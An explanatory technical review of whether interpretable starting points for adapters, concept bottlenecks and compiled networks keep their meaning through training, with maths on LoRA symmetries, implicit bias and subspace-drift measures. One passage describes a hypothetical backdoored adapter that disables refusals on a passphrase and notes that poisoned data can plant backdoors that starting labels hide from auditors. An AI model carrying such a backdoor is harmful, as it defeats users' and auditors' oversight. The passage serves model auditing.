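# Does an interpretable starting point leave a trained model interpretable?

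## What an interpretable starting point is and what is claimed for it

In an interpretable initialization, an engineer sets some of the starting weights of a neural network, or of a part added to one, to match named concepts, so that people can tell what those weights mean. Weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how a network turns an input into an output. They usually start out random or come from an earlier round of training, and nobody can say what any single one is for. Training changes the weights in many small steps that reduce the loss, a score of the network's errors. In free training, the loss measures only performance on the task, so no term in it rewards keeping the names accurate.

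Suppose an engineer wants a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. She finds a few directions inside the model labelled with concepts such as "ethical judgments" and "data privacy", copies them into an adapter (a small trainable add-on), and trains the adapter on examples of good refusals. The chatbot now refuses dangerous requests, and she calls the adapter interpretable because she knows what its directions stand for. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a more elaborate version of this method to build a safety adapter, SAILS, which they describe as having built-in interpretability. But the engineer's labels describe the directions she copied in, which may differ from the directions the chatbot uses after training.

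### Activations, dictionaries and adapters

A language model processes text in fragments called tokens. For each token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers called activations. In Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B, the list has 2,304 entries and can be treated as an arrow in a space of 2,304 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of proportions among the entries, and much interpretability research assumes that concepts correspond to directions. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) give honesty as an example in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*. Researchers record a model's activations on prompts that instruct it to be honest and on prompts that instruct it to lie. They treat the difference between the two sets of activations as the model's honesty direction and can use it to push new answers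 towards the truth. Wehner and colleagues point out that this method assumes the concept is stored as a direction, although a model could also store it along a curved surface.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers communicate through the residual stream, a running record for each token. Each layer reads the record and adds the result of its own computation, which any later component can then read. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the stream as encoding everything the model has computed about the token so far.

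Single entries of the residual stream rarely have a clean meaning, and the usual explanation is that a model packs in more concepts than it has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to pull the concepts apart. For an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

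The first formula, the encoder, turns $x$ into a much longer list $z$. The function ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and a sparsity rule (a penalty in the loss, or a cut that keeps only the largest few entries) drives most of the rest to zero. The second formula, the decoder, approximates $x$ by adding up a few columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each multiplied by its entry in $z$. One column together with its entry is a feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) uses ready-made SAEs with 16,384 features for activations of 3,584 numbers.

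None of this labels the features. People usually do that afterwards, by reading the texts on which a feature is strongly active or by running an automated procedure that does the same (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *VASAE*). Google has published dictionaries for its whole Gemma 3 family, so an engineer can use ready-made directions (*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, 2026).

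Even these starting labels deserve some caution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states explicitly that an SAE offers candidate directions rather than a unique set. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats a feature's encoder as the part that detects and its decoder as the part that generates. A label based on where a feature is active describes what the feature detects, but an engineer who copies the decoder column into an adapter copies what the feature writes. The label is evidence only about detection, although the two normally go together.

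The adapter itself is usually a LoRA adapter, short for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed it as a cheap form of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a new purpose. They freeze a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns and add the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$h = W_0x + BAx, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}.$$

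The rank $r$ is small. For a square matrix with 2,304 rows, a rank of 16 means training 73,728 numbers in place of 5.3 million. Leaving aside a constant scaling factor, the adapter's contribution is a sum of $r$ components,

$$BAx = \sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i\,(a_i \cdot x),$$

where $a_i$ is a row of $A$ and $b_i$ a column of $B$. The row determines which inputs the component responds to and how strongly. The column determines what it then adds to the output.

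Hu and colleagues start $A$ at random values and $B$ at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first. An interpretable start instead puts labelled directions into the columns of $B$. Unless the designer also finds labelled values for $A$, the labels initially describe only what each component writes, and the inputs that activate it are still to be learned.

Ordinary LoRA has a further complication. For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $M$,

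$$BA = (BM^{-1})(MA),$$

so infinitely many different sets of components give exactly the same behaviour. For this reason Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, regard the individual components of a LoRA adapter with rank above one as ill-posed objects to interpret. What all those versions of $B$ have in common is their span, meaning every direction that one can reach by combining the columns. On a map, north and east span the same plane as north-east and north-west. A label for "east" is still no description of "north-east".

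A concept bottleneck model (CBM) represents named concepts in the middle of the network. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes two parts, a concept encoder and a label predictor. The encoder turns an input, such as a photograph of a bird, into scores for concepts such as black wings or medium size. The predictor then turns the concept representations into a species. Training uses a task loss for the species and a concept loss that compares the scores with annotations. Designers can train the two parts independently, train the encoder before the predictor, or train both jointly on a weighted sum of the losses. The layout also allows interventions, in which a user who sees a wrong score for black wings can overwrite it and check whether the predicted species changes as an expert would expect.

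### Three families of readable start

The refusal example is an adapter initialized from SAE directions. At the start, the columns of $B$ are readable, unless the engineer has first reduced many features to a few perpendicular directions, in which case only their span is readable. Unconstrained training may then change every entry of both $A$ and $B$. $W_0$ stays frozen, so the base model's dictionary still fits the base model. But the adapted model has activations that the SAE was not trained on, and Prasanth K argues that a safety audit using the base model's dictionary may therefore miss what an adapter adds.

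Concept layers are another family, and the CBM is the standard example. A CBM's names come from the concept loss, not the starting weights, but the promise to the user is the same. The readable part is the list of concepts and the intended meaning of each score. Joint training may change how the encoder computes the scores, and the scores can come to carry information beyond the named concept, which researchers call leakage.

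Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, add a fixed layer of this kind to a language model that already works. They run a text about each concept, such as its name or definition, through the model's earlier layers and keep the resulting direction. The new layer measures how similar an activation is to each of these directions, 100 of them in their experiments, and rebuilds the activation from those similarities alone. This loses information, so they retrain the later layers to compensate. They insist on keeping the earlier layers frozen because the concept directions came from those layers. If the earlier layers changed, a text about politics would produce a different activation, but the concept layer would still measure similarity to the old direction, so its labels would be wrong even though its weights had not changed.

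A more recent design, *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026), freezes even more. It builds a bottleneck from the features of a frozen SAE, selects the few dozen that a task needs, and names them last. After selection, further training affects only how the predictor uses the concepts. The predictor may still rely on a well-named concept for the wrong reason. For example, a skin-cancer classifier might have an accurate "ruler in the photograph" concept and treat it as a sign of cancer, because doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them.

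The remaining family consists of sparse or anchored bases, which are meant to give the network readable components without fixing all of them beforehand. Masiak and colleagues' TopKLoRA is the sparse kind. It changes the adapter's formula so that only the $k$ most active components contribute for each token, for example 8 out of 64. This removes the mixing freedom described above, except for reordering and rescaling, so each component becomes a definite object that could be named. The components have no names at the start. Only the structure is readable then, and training on the task determines the content of each component.

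Anchoring ties chosen concepts to chosen positions in a model's internal space. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) trained small networks to reproduce colours and reserved the first axis of that space for red. Fewer than one in a thousand training examples carried a "red" label. An extra loss term pulled those examples towards the axis, while training determined where the other colours went. The position of red is therefore known by design. Training may still lead the network to use the red axis for other colours, so one version of the method adds a term that pushes everything else away from it.

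Zhang and colleagues anchor features more loosely. They pull each feature of an SAE towards the nearest token embedding, the vector that represents a token at the language model's input, and name the feature after that token. The feature can still move, and the method looks up the nearest token again during training, so a feature that starts nearest to "doctor" could end nearest to "nurse" and take that name. A feature may not keep its starting label, but the advantage is that its final label is based on its final direction.

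The families also mix. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for instance, adds a bottleneck of user-chosen concepts alongside a frozen SAE.

### Three claims that get run together

Someone who calls a trained system of this sort interpretable could mean that its starting components had readable labels, which is a claim about history. They could mean that the final weights, or their span, lie near the starting ones, which is a claim about distance. Or they could mean that the final components do what their labels describe and together account for the system's behaviour, which is a claim about function. Only the function claim is about what the trained model does, and it does not follow from the other two.

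The engineer's refusal adapter shows why. Suppose it has two components, whose columns in $B$ start as perpendicular directions labelled "refusal" and "legal language". Training then turns the first column by 80°, towards a direction that nobody has labelled. The history claim is still true, but the distance claim is now false.

If training turns the column by only 10°, about 97% of its squared length still lies along the refusal direction, which most people would accept as close. But the matching row of $A$, which never had a label, could have learned to respond to the word "how". The component would then push the chatbot towards refusal equally when a user asks how to build a bomb and when a user asks how to bake bread. Anyone who took the label to mean "refuses dangerous requests" would be wrong about what the component does, even though the labelled column has hardly moved.

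Comparing spans can hide the same failure more completely. Suppose the two columns become the sum and difference of the original pair, rescaled to their old length. Their span is unchanged, so the distance between the old and new spans is zero. But the first component now writes refusal and legal language in equal parts, and neither of the old labels describes it.

The function claim has two parts, that the labels are accurate and that the labelled components explain the behaviour, and here too one can be true without the other. Suppose both components still match their labels in every respect, but the adapter also has components in other layers, one of which turns refusals off whenever a prompt contains a certain passphrase. The labelled components then fail to explain the behaviour that matters most. Masiak and colleagues test strictly whether a set of components implements a behaviour.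 They first set those components to zero, and the behaviour must disappear on every prompt in a held-out test set. They then set everything else in the adapter to zero instead, and the behaviour must persist about as reliably as in the intact model. The first check shows whether the set is necessary and the second whether it is sufficient. Neither shows that the labels are right, so a full function claim also needs evidence for the labels.

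A system can also satisfy the function claim without the distance claim. A component may move far from its starting point during training and still be just as easy to name, provided that someone examines it again and gives it a new label. The movement is not itself a defect, but it is a mistake to keep using the old label without checking it.

The difference matters in practice to people who audit models. Masiak and colleagues note that fine-tuning data often comes from sources that nobody can verify, and that a small fraction of poisoned examples is enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger in the prompt. Some backdoors have survived later safety training. An auditor who received the refusal adapter with its list of starting labels would see "ethical judgments" and "data privacy" and nothing worrying. The list would look the same whether the training data was clean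 or poisoned, because the engineer wrote it before training the adapter. If the auditor then tried to repair the model, switching off a component because of its outdated label may remove something useful and leave the backdoor in place.

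## What training can preserve, in theory, and how movement is measured

Free training does not reward accurate labels, so a label stays accurate only if training happens to leave the weights it describes unchanged, or moves them without changing what they do. Theory can show when that is likely, starting with a case where the loss is the same whether or not the labels are accurate.

### What the loss leaves open

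Take the refusal adapter with two components. The columns of $B$ are $b_1$, labelled "refusal", and $b_2$, labelled "legal language", and they are perpendicular and of length one. Suppose that on some prompt the rows of $A$ give $a_1 \cdot x = 2$ and $a_2 \cdot x = 0$. The adapter then adds $2b_1$, which is pure refusal. Now rotate the columns by 45°,

$$b_1' = \frac{b_1 + b_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad b_2' = \frac{b_2 - b_1}{\sqrt 2},$$

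and rotate the rows of $A$ in the same way. On the same prompt the rows now give $\sqrt 2$ and $-\sqrt 2$, and the adapter adds

$$\sqrt 2\, b_1' - \sqrt 2\, b_2' = (b_1 + b_2) - (b_2 - b_1) = 2b_1.$$

The two versions also give the same outputs on every other prompt, so they have the same loss. But $b_1'$ writes refusal and legal language in equal parts, and $b_2'$ writes legal language minus refusal, so neither label fits either column.

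This is the identity $BA = (BM^{-1})(MA)$ again, where $M$ is a rotation. The loss depends on the two matrices only through their product, so it can determine the span of $B$ but not its individual columns.

The symmetry alone does not make labels drift, because plain gradient descent steps in the direction in which the loss falls fastest, which is perpendicular to the directions along which the loss stays constant. But the steps that improve $BA$ also change the columns, and once those steps have mixed two labels, nothing in the loss separates them again.

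Some methods mix the components on purpose. In *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?*, Subedi, Shen and Zhao (2026) pause training after a few passes through the data, replace the rows of $A$ with perpendicular rows of length one that have the same span, and recompute $B$ so that the product stays the same to within one part in a million. They do this to improve later training, and their adapters are unlabelled, so no labels are lost. In a labelled adapter whose rows were no longer perpendicular, the same operation would add labelled columns together, and no test of the model's behaviour at that moment could detect it.

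Requiring perpendicular rows throughout training reduces the freedom but does not remove it. Singh, Zaki and colleagues (2026), in *Making LoRA Identifiable*, prove that if the rows of $A$ are perpendicular and have length one both before and after a change of version, then $M$ must be a rotation or a reflection. This rules out stretching and shearing but still allows the 45° example, which is a rotation.

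A nonlinearity between $A$ and $B$ does exclude it. The TopKLoRA adapter of Masiak and colleagues applies a ReLU there and then keeps only the $k$ largest entries. In the example, the ReLU leaves the original version's $(2, 0)$ unchanged, so the adapter still adds $2b_1$. In the rotated version, the ReLU turns $(\sqrt 2, -\sqrt 2)$ into $(\sqrt 2, 0)$, so the adapter adds $\sqrt 2\, b_1' = b_1 + b_2$. The two versions now produce different outputs, so one can have a lower loss than the other.

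Because a ReLU acts on each entry separately, the only changes that preserve its computation are those made without mixing entries, which means reordering the components or multiplying a row by a positive number and dividing its column by the same number. The top-$k$ rule restricts the rescaling further because it compares entries with one another, so doubling a single row could push a different component out of the top $k$. Masiak and colleagues conclude that only reordering and one common rescaling remain. This makes it possible to check a component's label at any point in training, but the component can still gradually become something else.

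### What the data leave alone

The clearest guarantee that part of a start survives comes from least squares, in which a model predicts $w \cdot x$ and training minimizes the squared error. Stack the training inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the targets in a vector $y$. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, X^{\top}(Xw - y).$$

Whatever the errors are, $X^{\top}$ turns them into a weighted sum of the training inputs, so $w$ never moves in any direction outside the span of those inputs. If the data allow a perfect fit and the learning rate is small enough, training ends at

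$$w_\infty = (I - P)\,w_0 + X^{+}y,$$

where $P$ projects onto the span of the inputs and $X^{+}y$ is the shortest weight vector that fits the data. The first term is the part of the start that lies outside the data's span, and it survives exactly. The second term contains nothing of the start.

*Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) states the result geometrically. Of all the weight vectors that fit perfectly, gradient descent reaches the one closest to where it began. *Direction Matters* (2020) notes that this also holds for stochastic gradient descent, which uses only some of the examples at each step. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) extends the confinement to the span beyond squared error to a broad range of losses, because the gradient of any loss that depends on $w \cdot x$ is a multiple of $x$.

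The guarantee covers the part of the starting weights that the task did not use, as a small case shows. Suppose a model starts at $w_0 = (1, 1, 0)$ and trains on one example, $x = (1, 0, 0)$ with target $y = 3$. Its first prediction is 1, which is too low by 2. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weights go to $(2, 1, 0)$, then $(2.5, 1, 0)$, then $(2.75, 1, 0)$, and converge to $(3, 1, 0)$. Now suppose an engineer had chosen the first weight to respond to mentions of weapons and the second to mentions of courts. Training replaced her value for weapons with 3, and would have done so from any starting value. Her value for courts survived because no training input mentioned a court, which also means it contributed nothing to any prediction during training. It can still matter later, because it will contribute to the model's output on a prompt about a court.

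The part that training preserves also doesn't have to match the labeled parts. If the input is changed to $x = (1, 1, 0)$ and the target stays at 3, every step raises the first two weights equally, and training ends at $(1.5, 1.5, 0)$. Training has preserved the difference between the two weights, but it has changed both of the weights themselves, which are what the labels described.

Several things weaken the guarantee in a real network, beginning with the amount of data. A layer of Gemma 2 2B reads 2,304 numbers per token, so 2,304 tokens with linearly independent activations are enough to span the whole input space, and fine-tuning sets are usually much larger. Along a direction in which the inputs have singular value $s$ (a measure of how much the data as a whole lie along it), the remaining least-squares error shrinks by a factor of $1 - \eta s^2$ per step. The weights therefore change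 slowly along directions that are rare in the data, and a short run can leave them close to their starting values there.

Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks all weights a little at every step, removes even the exact guarantee. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that least squares with such a penalty ends near the shortest solution wherever it began. In the court example, with a step size of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.01 in that book's formula, the unused weight shrinks by 0.2% per step, leaving 82% of its starting value after 100 steps and 14% after 1,000. The optimizer also matters, because Adam, the usual choice for LoRA, rescales each weight's step separately. For an input of $(2, 1, 0)$, Adam's first step changes the first two weights by about the same amount, which takes $w$ out of the span of the data.

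With more than one layer, the mathematics needs further conditions. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) shows that training a network of two linear layers reaches the shortest solution, but only from starting weights that satisfy conditions computed from the training data. Starting both layers at zero satisfies them, but the weights then never move. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) studies networks whose perfect solutions are rotated versions of one another, much like the versions of a LoRA adapter, and finds that noise-free training reaches the solution nearest to the start. This result is for a small, idealized network, however, and the nearest rotation may still be far from the start.

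Preserving only some of a model's original features can harm its performance on unfamiliar inputs. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) analyses a linear feature extractor with a prediction layer, or head, on top. Fine-tuning changes the features only for inputs in the span of the training data. The head adapts to these changed features, so it can combine the unchanged features of unfamiliar inputs in a way that no longer suits them.

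Low training loss does not show that fine-tuning has preserved the original features. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) fine-tuned small networks by several methods, then refitted the output weights (the head) to test how well the final features still served the original task. All the methods that changed the features reached almost zero training loss. Ordinary full fine-tuning distorted the original features from the start, while a method that trains at two very different speeds barely distorted them. Training the head first delayed the damage, but further training still degraded the features. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, attributes changes in the features to the gap between prediction and target. This is consistent with the delay, because the gap is smaller when the head already predicts well.

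### Why the two halves of an adapter move at different speeds

LoRA has a source of inertia of its own. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole update $BA$. Leaving out a constant factor, the gradients of the two matrices are

$$\nabla_B L = G A^{\top}, \qquad \nabla_A L = B^{\top} G.$$

Each is proportional to the other matrix. With the usual start of $B = 0$, the gradient of $A$ is exactly zero at the first step and stays small while $B$ is small. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, write out the result after many steps. If $S_B$ and $S_A$ are the sums of the steps taken so far, then

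$$BA = \eta\, S_B A_0 + \eta^2 S_B S_A.$$

$A$'s movement appears only in the $\eta^2$ term, which is small early in training. So at first the adapter mostly learns what to output for the input directions it started with.

An engineer who puts her labels in $B$ can start $A$ at zero instead. The labelled columns then stay still at first while $A$ learns. Liu and colleagues tried both arrangements with unlabelled adapters and found that the side that started at zero generally turned more. Labels should therefore last longer on the side with nonzero starting values. But in this arrangement the engineer hasn't specified which inputs activate each component. Those depend on $A$, the side that changes more.

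A labelled $A$ matrix that stays near its starting values is not evidence that it is meaningful, because a random $A$ can stay near its starting values too. Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, fine-tuned the language model LLaMA2-7B on classification and on summarization. The $A$ matrices from the two tasks were very similar, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of shared knowledge. When Ban and Ji changed the random starting values, the similarity largely disappeared, even between two runs on the same task. The original matrices were similar because both had hardly moved from the same random start.

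In *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024) argue that a random $A$ kept fixed during training should perform nearly as well as a trained one. But when Singh and colleagues trained one adapter on several tasks in succession, it scored an average of 54.6 across three task sequences with a fixed random $A$, compared with 70.6 when $A$ was trained.

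### When the starting direction affects accuracy

Subedi and colleagues (November 2026) studied whether it matters where $A$ starts. Their method, PivotLoRA, runs the training examples through the frozen model, finds the directions in which the activations vary most, and starts the rows of $A$ in the span of those directions. They compared it with ordinary LoRA on BERT-base, a small language model with 768-dimensional activations, using six classification tasks and 16 to 256 labelled examples. PivotLoRA scored higher in 29 of the 30 settings.

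They also measured how well the starting span suited each task. Their alignment score is the share of the differences between the classes' average activations that lies inside the span. A random span of rank 8 would capture about 1%, and PivotLoRA's starting span captured up to 84%. Across seven tasks, the correlation between this score and the gain over ordinary LoRA was 0.93. Giving a random start the same special learning rates did not reproduce the benefit, which suggests that the starting directions matter. But part of the gain came from the choice of learning rate. On three tasks with 64 examples each, tuning the rate separately for every method cut the average lead from 13.9 points to 4.5.

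PivotLoRA's advantage shrank as the training data grew. On BERT-base it averaged 6.9 points with up to 64 examples, 3.2 points with 128 or 256, and 0.4 points on the full training sets, where PivotLoRA won on only three of six tasks. This pattern is consistent with the least-squares picture, in which the starting point has more influence when there are few examples relative to the number of dimensions. It would also appear if ordinary LoRA found equally good directions once it had enough data.

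Subedi and colleagues found that a well-chosen starting span can help a model learn from few examples. They measured accuracy, not readability, so their result doesn't show whether a person could still read the directions after training. The starting directions had no names, and in the classification runs the researchers applied a random rotation within the starting span, so any name attached to a single direction would have been lost before the first training step.

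The evidence on movement is also limited. In classification, the size of $A$ stayed within about 5% of its starting value until the pivot, but a matrix can change direction a lot without changing size. In runs on reasoning problems with the larger model Llama-3.1-8B, $A$ grew to 5.7 times its starting size before the pivot and came to rely on about two or fewer of its eight directions. Slow early movement is therefore a tendency that depends on the training setup.

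### A frozen direction in a changing network

A labelled direction can change meaning even when it is frozen, so Bidusa and Markovitch also freeze the layers before their concept layer. Suppose a frozen detector for politics outputs the first of two activation numbers. A political text produces the activation $(5, 0)$ and a sports text produces $(0, 5)$, so the detector gives 5 for the political text and 0 for the sports text. Further training of the earlier layers then rotates the activations to $(3, -4)$ for the political text and $(4, 3)$ for the sports text. The model has lost no information, since the two texts are as distinct as before, but the detector now gives 3 for the political text and 4 for the sports text.

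Changes in later layers can also alter the effect of a direction that a component writes, even if the direction itself stays the same. A component may go on adding the same "refusal" vector while training changes a later layer so that the vector triggers a polite opening sentence. This can happen even with a frozen base model if there are adapters in several places. Masiak and colleagues point out that a component that becomes active changes the activations that every later adapter receives. Models usually have adapters in many places. Subedi and colleagues, for example, used 24 in BERT-base and 64 in each of their larger classification models.

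### Angles, distance and overlap

Researchers use principal angles to measure how far a span has moved. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Steele, 2026) gives the standard definition. The first principal angle, $\theta_1$, is the smallest angle between a unit vector $u$ in one span and a unit vector $v$ in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, but using only vectors perpendicular to the ones already chosen, until there are $r$ angles. In practice, researchers compute the angles from two matrices, $U_1$ and $U_2$, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the first and second spaces, respectively. The singular values of $U_1^{\top}U_2$ are the cosines of the angles.

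Two common measures condense the angles into one number. Grassmann distance, named after the mathematical space whose points are spans, is

$$d_G = \sqrt{\theta_1^2 + \dots + \theta_r^2},$$

with the angles in radians. It runs from 0 for identical spans to $\tfrac{\pi}{2}\sqrt r$ for fully perpendicular ones, which is about 6.28 at rank 16. Overlap is

$$\frac{1}{r}\,\lVert U_1^{\top}U_2 \rVert_F^2 = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\cos^2\theta_i,$$

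where the double bars with the subscript $F$ mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. Liu and colleagues use overlap to follow adapters through training.

Neither measure tracks individual labels, but the cosine between each column and its starting direction does. The table applies all of these measures to an adapter with two perpendicular labelled columns.

| What happened to the two columns | Cosine with own start | Principal angles | Overlap | Grassmann distance |
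|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed by a 45° rotation within their span | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0° and 0° | 100% | 0 |
| One kept, the other replaced by a new perpendicular direction | 1 and 0 | 0° and 90° | 50% | 1.57 |
| Each turned 45° towards a different new direction | 0.71 and 0.71 | 45° and 45° | 50% | 1.11 |

Overlap is perfect in the case where both labels have become mixtures. The other two cases have the same overlap, although one of them leaves a label fully intact. Column cosines cannot distinguish mixing within the span from movement out of it. A report of drift therefore needs both kinds of measure.

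The measured movement also depends on whether the columns are realigned before they are compared. Singh and colleagues rotate the old $B$ to match the new one as closely as possible before comparing columns. This suits their purpose because they want to merge adapters without a spurious mismatch. In an audit of labels, it would undo the 45° rotation and make the mixed columns look unchanged.

Any overlap needs to be compared with a chance baseline. A random unit vector in $d$ dimensions has, on average, a share $r/d$ of its squared length inside a given span of rank $r$, so two unrelated spans of rank $r$ have an expected overlap of $r/d$. For rank 16 in Gemma 2 2B, that is 16/2304, or 0.7%. An overlap of 10% would be about 14 times chance, but 90% of the span would still lie outside the other one. The baseline rises with rank. In a layer with 512 dimensions, it is 1.6% at rank 8 and 25%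 at rank 128. For this reason, *Ori* (2026) simulates a separate random baseline for each rank when it tracks the overlap between gradient subspaces ten training steps apart. Picking the best match for a direction from a large dictionary raises the chance level further.

These measures show that the training method affects how long a span lasts. Liu and colleagues trained adapters for eight models on mathematics problems and compared each later span with the one at step 5. At small learning rates, reinforcement learning turned the spans much faster than supervised fine-tuning did. They traced the difference to how the reinforcement learning algorithm scores answers. It samples several answers to each problem and scores each one relative to the group's average. According to their analysis, subtracting the average removes much of the signal that the answers share, which otherwise keeps successive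 updates pointing in similar directions. If labelled adapters behave the same way, a safety adapter trained by reinforcement learning could leave its readable span sooner than one trained on example answers at the same small learning rate.

Drift through a small angle can still affect what an adapter does. Singh and colleagues found that $A$ drifted by an average of 3.5° on a sequence of four text-classification tasks and 12.6° on a sequence of 14 more varied tasks. If every angle were 12.6°, the overlap would still be 95%. Yet freezing $A$ after the first task lowered performance by 8.4 points on the varied sequence and 1.9 points on the classification tasks. The varied tasks evidently depended on this small movement.

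Overlap also counts every direction equally, however much the adapter uses it. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, found that one adapter with a nominal rank of 896 spread its update as if it had only about 361 directions, and the reasoning runs of Subedi and colleagues used their directions even less evenly. If a rank-16 adapter kept 14 directions unchanged but barely used them, and relied almost entirely on two that training had replaced, its overlap with the labelled start would be 87.5%, but the labels would describe almost none of what it does.

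## Experiments that start from known rules, programs and filters

Researchers can't tell whether training has changed what a component means unless they know what it meant before. The labels on a language model's features are approximate, so a label that doesn't fit after training may have been wrong from the start. Some experiments avoid this uncertainty by building the starting network from something with an exact meaning, such as a set of logical rules, a short computer program or a bank of audio filters.

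### Rules from molecular biology

In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (1994), Towell and Shavlik described KBANN, a system that turns experts' rules into a neural network. Suppose one rule is that A holds if B and C both hold. KBANN creates a unit each for A, B and C, gives the links from B and C to A large weights, and sets A's threshold so that A activates only if both are active. It also adds links with small weights where the rules have none, so that training can learn conditions the experts missed. Before training, the network gives the same answers as the rules. Ordinary training on classified examples then adjusts all the weights.

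Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* describes how to turn the trained network back into rules. For each unit, their algorithm groups incoming links with similar weights and replaces every weight with its group's average. It drops the groups that never affect whether the unit activates, readjusts the thresholds, and writes what is left as a rule. In their example, unit Z has seven incoming links and a threshold of 10.9. After averaging, the links from A, C and F each have a weight of 6.1, and the other four each have a weight of 1.1. Two of the larger weights add up to 12.2, enough to activate Z, but one larger weight and all four smaller ones add up to only 10.5. The four links with smaller weights therefore never affect whether Z activates, and the rule becomes "Z if at least two of A, C and F".

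The algorithm works out the conditions from the trained weights but takes the names from the original rules. Towell and Shavlik state that this assumes training does not significantly shift the meaning of units. They report that the assumption held in trained networks, but they give no measurement.

The method was tested on two DNA tasks, recognizing promoters, where a cell starts copying a gene, and finding splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. The starting rules classified 50% of the promoter examples and 61% of the splice-junction examples correctly. Training improved accuracy on both tasks, and the rules extracted from the trained networks classified unseen examples at least as accurately as the networks did. This accuracy doesn't show that the names of the intermediate units still describe what those units detect, because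 swapping two of the names throughout the extracted rules wouldn't change any classification.

The extracted rules are better evidence. The starting rules required a promoter to have both "contact" and "conformation", and contact required two patterns, "minus-35" and "minus-10", named for their positions relative to the start of the gene. The extracted rules drop conformation and require only minus-35 and minus-10. One starting rule for minus-10 required the exact sequence TATAAT, but the extracted rules accept partial matches and count some bases as evidence against a match. A purely symbolic learning system dropped the same starting rules, so Towell and Shavlik attribute the loss to the data rather than to their method.

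So the name "minus-10" still referred to the right stretch of DNA, but anyone relying on its original definition would have been wrong about which sequences activated the unit. During training, the network had also built features that no starting rule described. In *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1991), Towell, Craven and Shavlik extracted separate rules for these features.

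Engineers ran into a related problem with neuro-fuzzy systems, which use rules such as "if the temperature is high, open the valve" and let training adjust what "high" means. Each word has a curve that gives the degree to which it applies at each temperature. Suppose the curves for "low", "medium" and "high" start with peaks at 10, 20 and 30 °C. If training can move the curves freely to reduce the error, the peak for "medium" can end up at 32 °C, above the peak for "high", or two curves can nearly coincide. The tuned rules may be more accurate, but they no longer make sense, even though they still read like sentences.

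Designers responded by restricting the tuning. The curves must keep their order, neighbouring curves must overlap by a reasonable amount, and every rule that uses a word must use the same curve for it. These restrictions can reduce accuracy, and they preserve only the relations between the words. "High" could still move from 30 to 45 °C as long as it stays above "medium".

### Programs compiled into transformers

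A transformer can also start from a known program. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The compiler traces which operations depend on which and works out the values each variable can take. It turns each operation into either an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, or an MLP block, which transforms the information at one position. It then arranges the blocks in layers and writes out the weights, storing each variable in the residual stream along directions perpendicular to those of every other variable.

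One program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The model compiled from it has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, one records whether the current token is an "x", and one holds the running fraction. The model has not been trained, so these descriptions of its dimensions are all exact.

Lindner and colleagues then used training to squeeze such models into fewer dimensions. They froze every compiled weight and trained a single matrix $W$, which translates between the original residual stream and a smaller one. The loss was

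$$L_{\text{out}} + \sum_i \lVert h_i(x) - \hat h_i(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $L_{\text{out}}$ measures errors in the final answer, and $h_i$ and $\hat h_i$ are the outputs of layer $i$ in the original and the compressed model. The sum penalizes the compressed model for computing anything different along the way, so this setup protects the starting meaning much more than free training does.

The fraction program worked about as well in 6 dimensions as in 14. With 8 dimensions, the variables needed for the task mostly kept their own dimensions, and the inputs for irrelevant letters disappeared.

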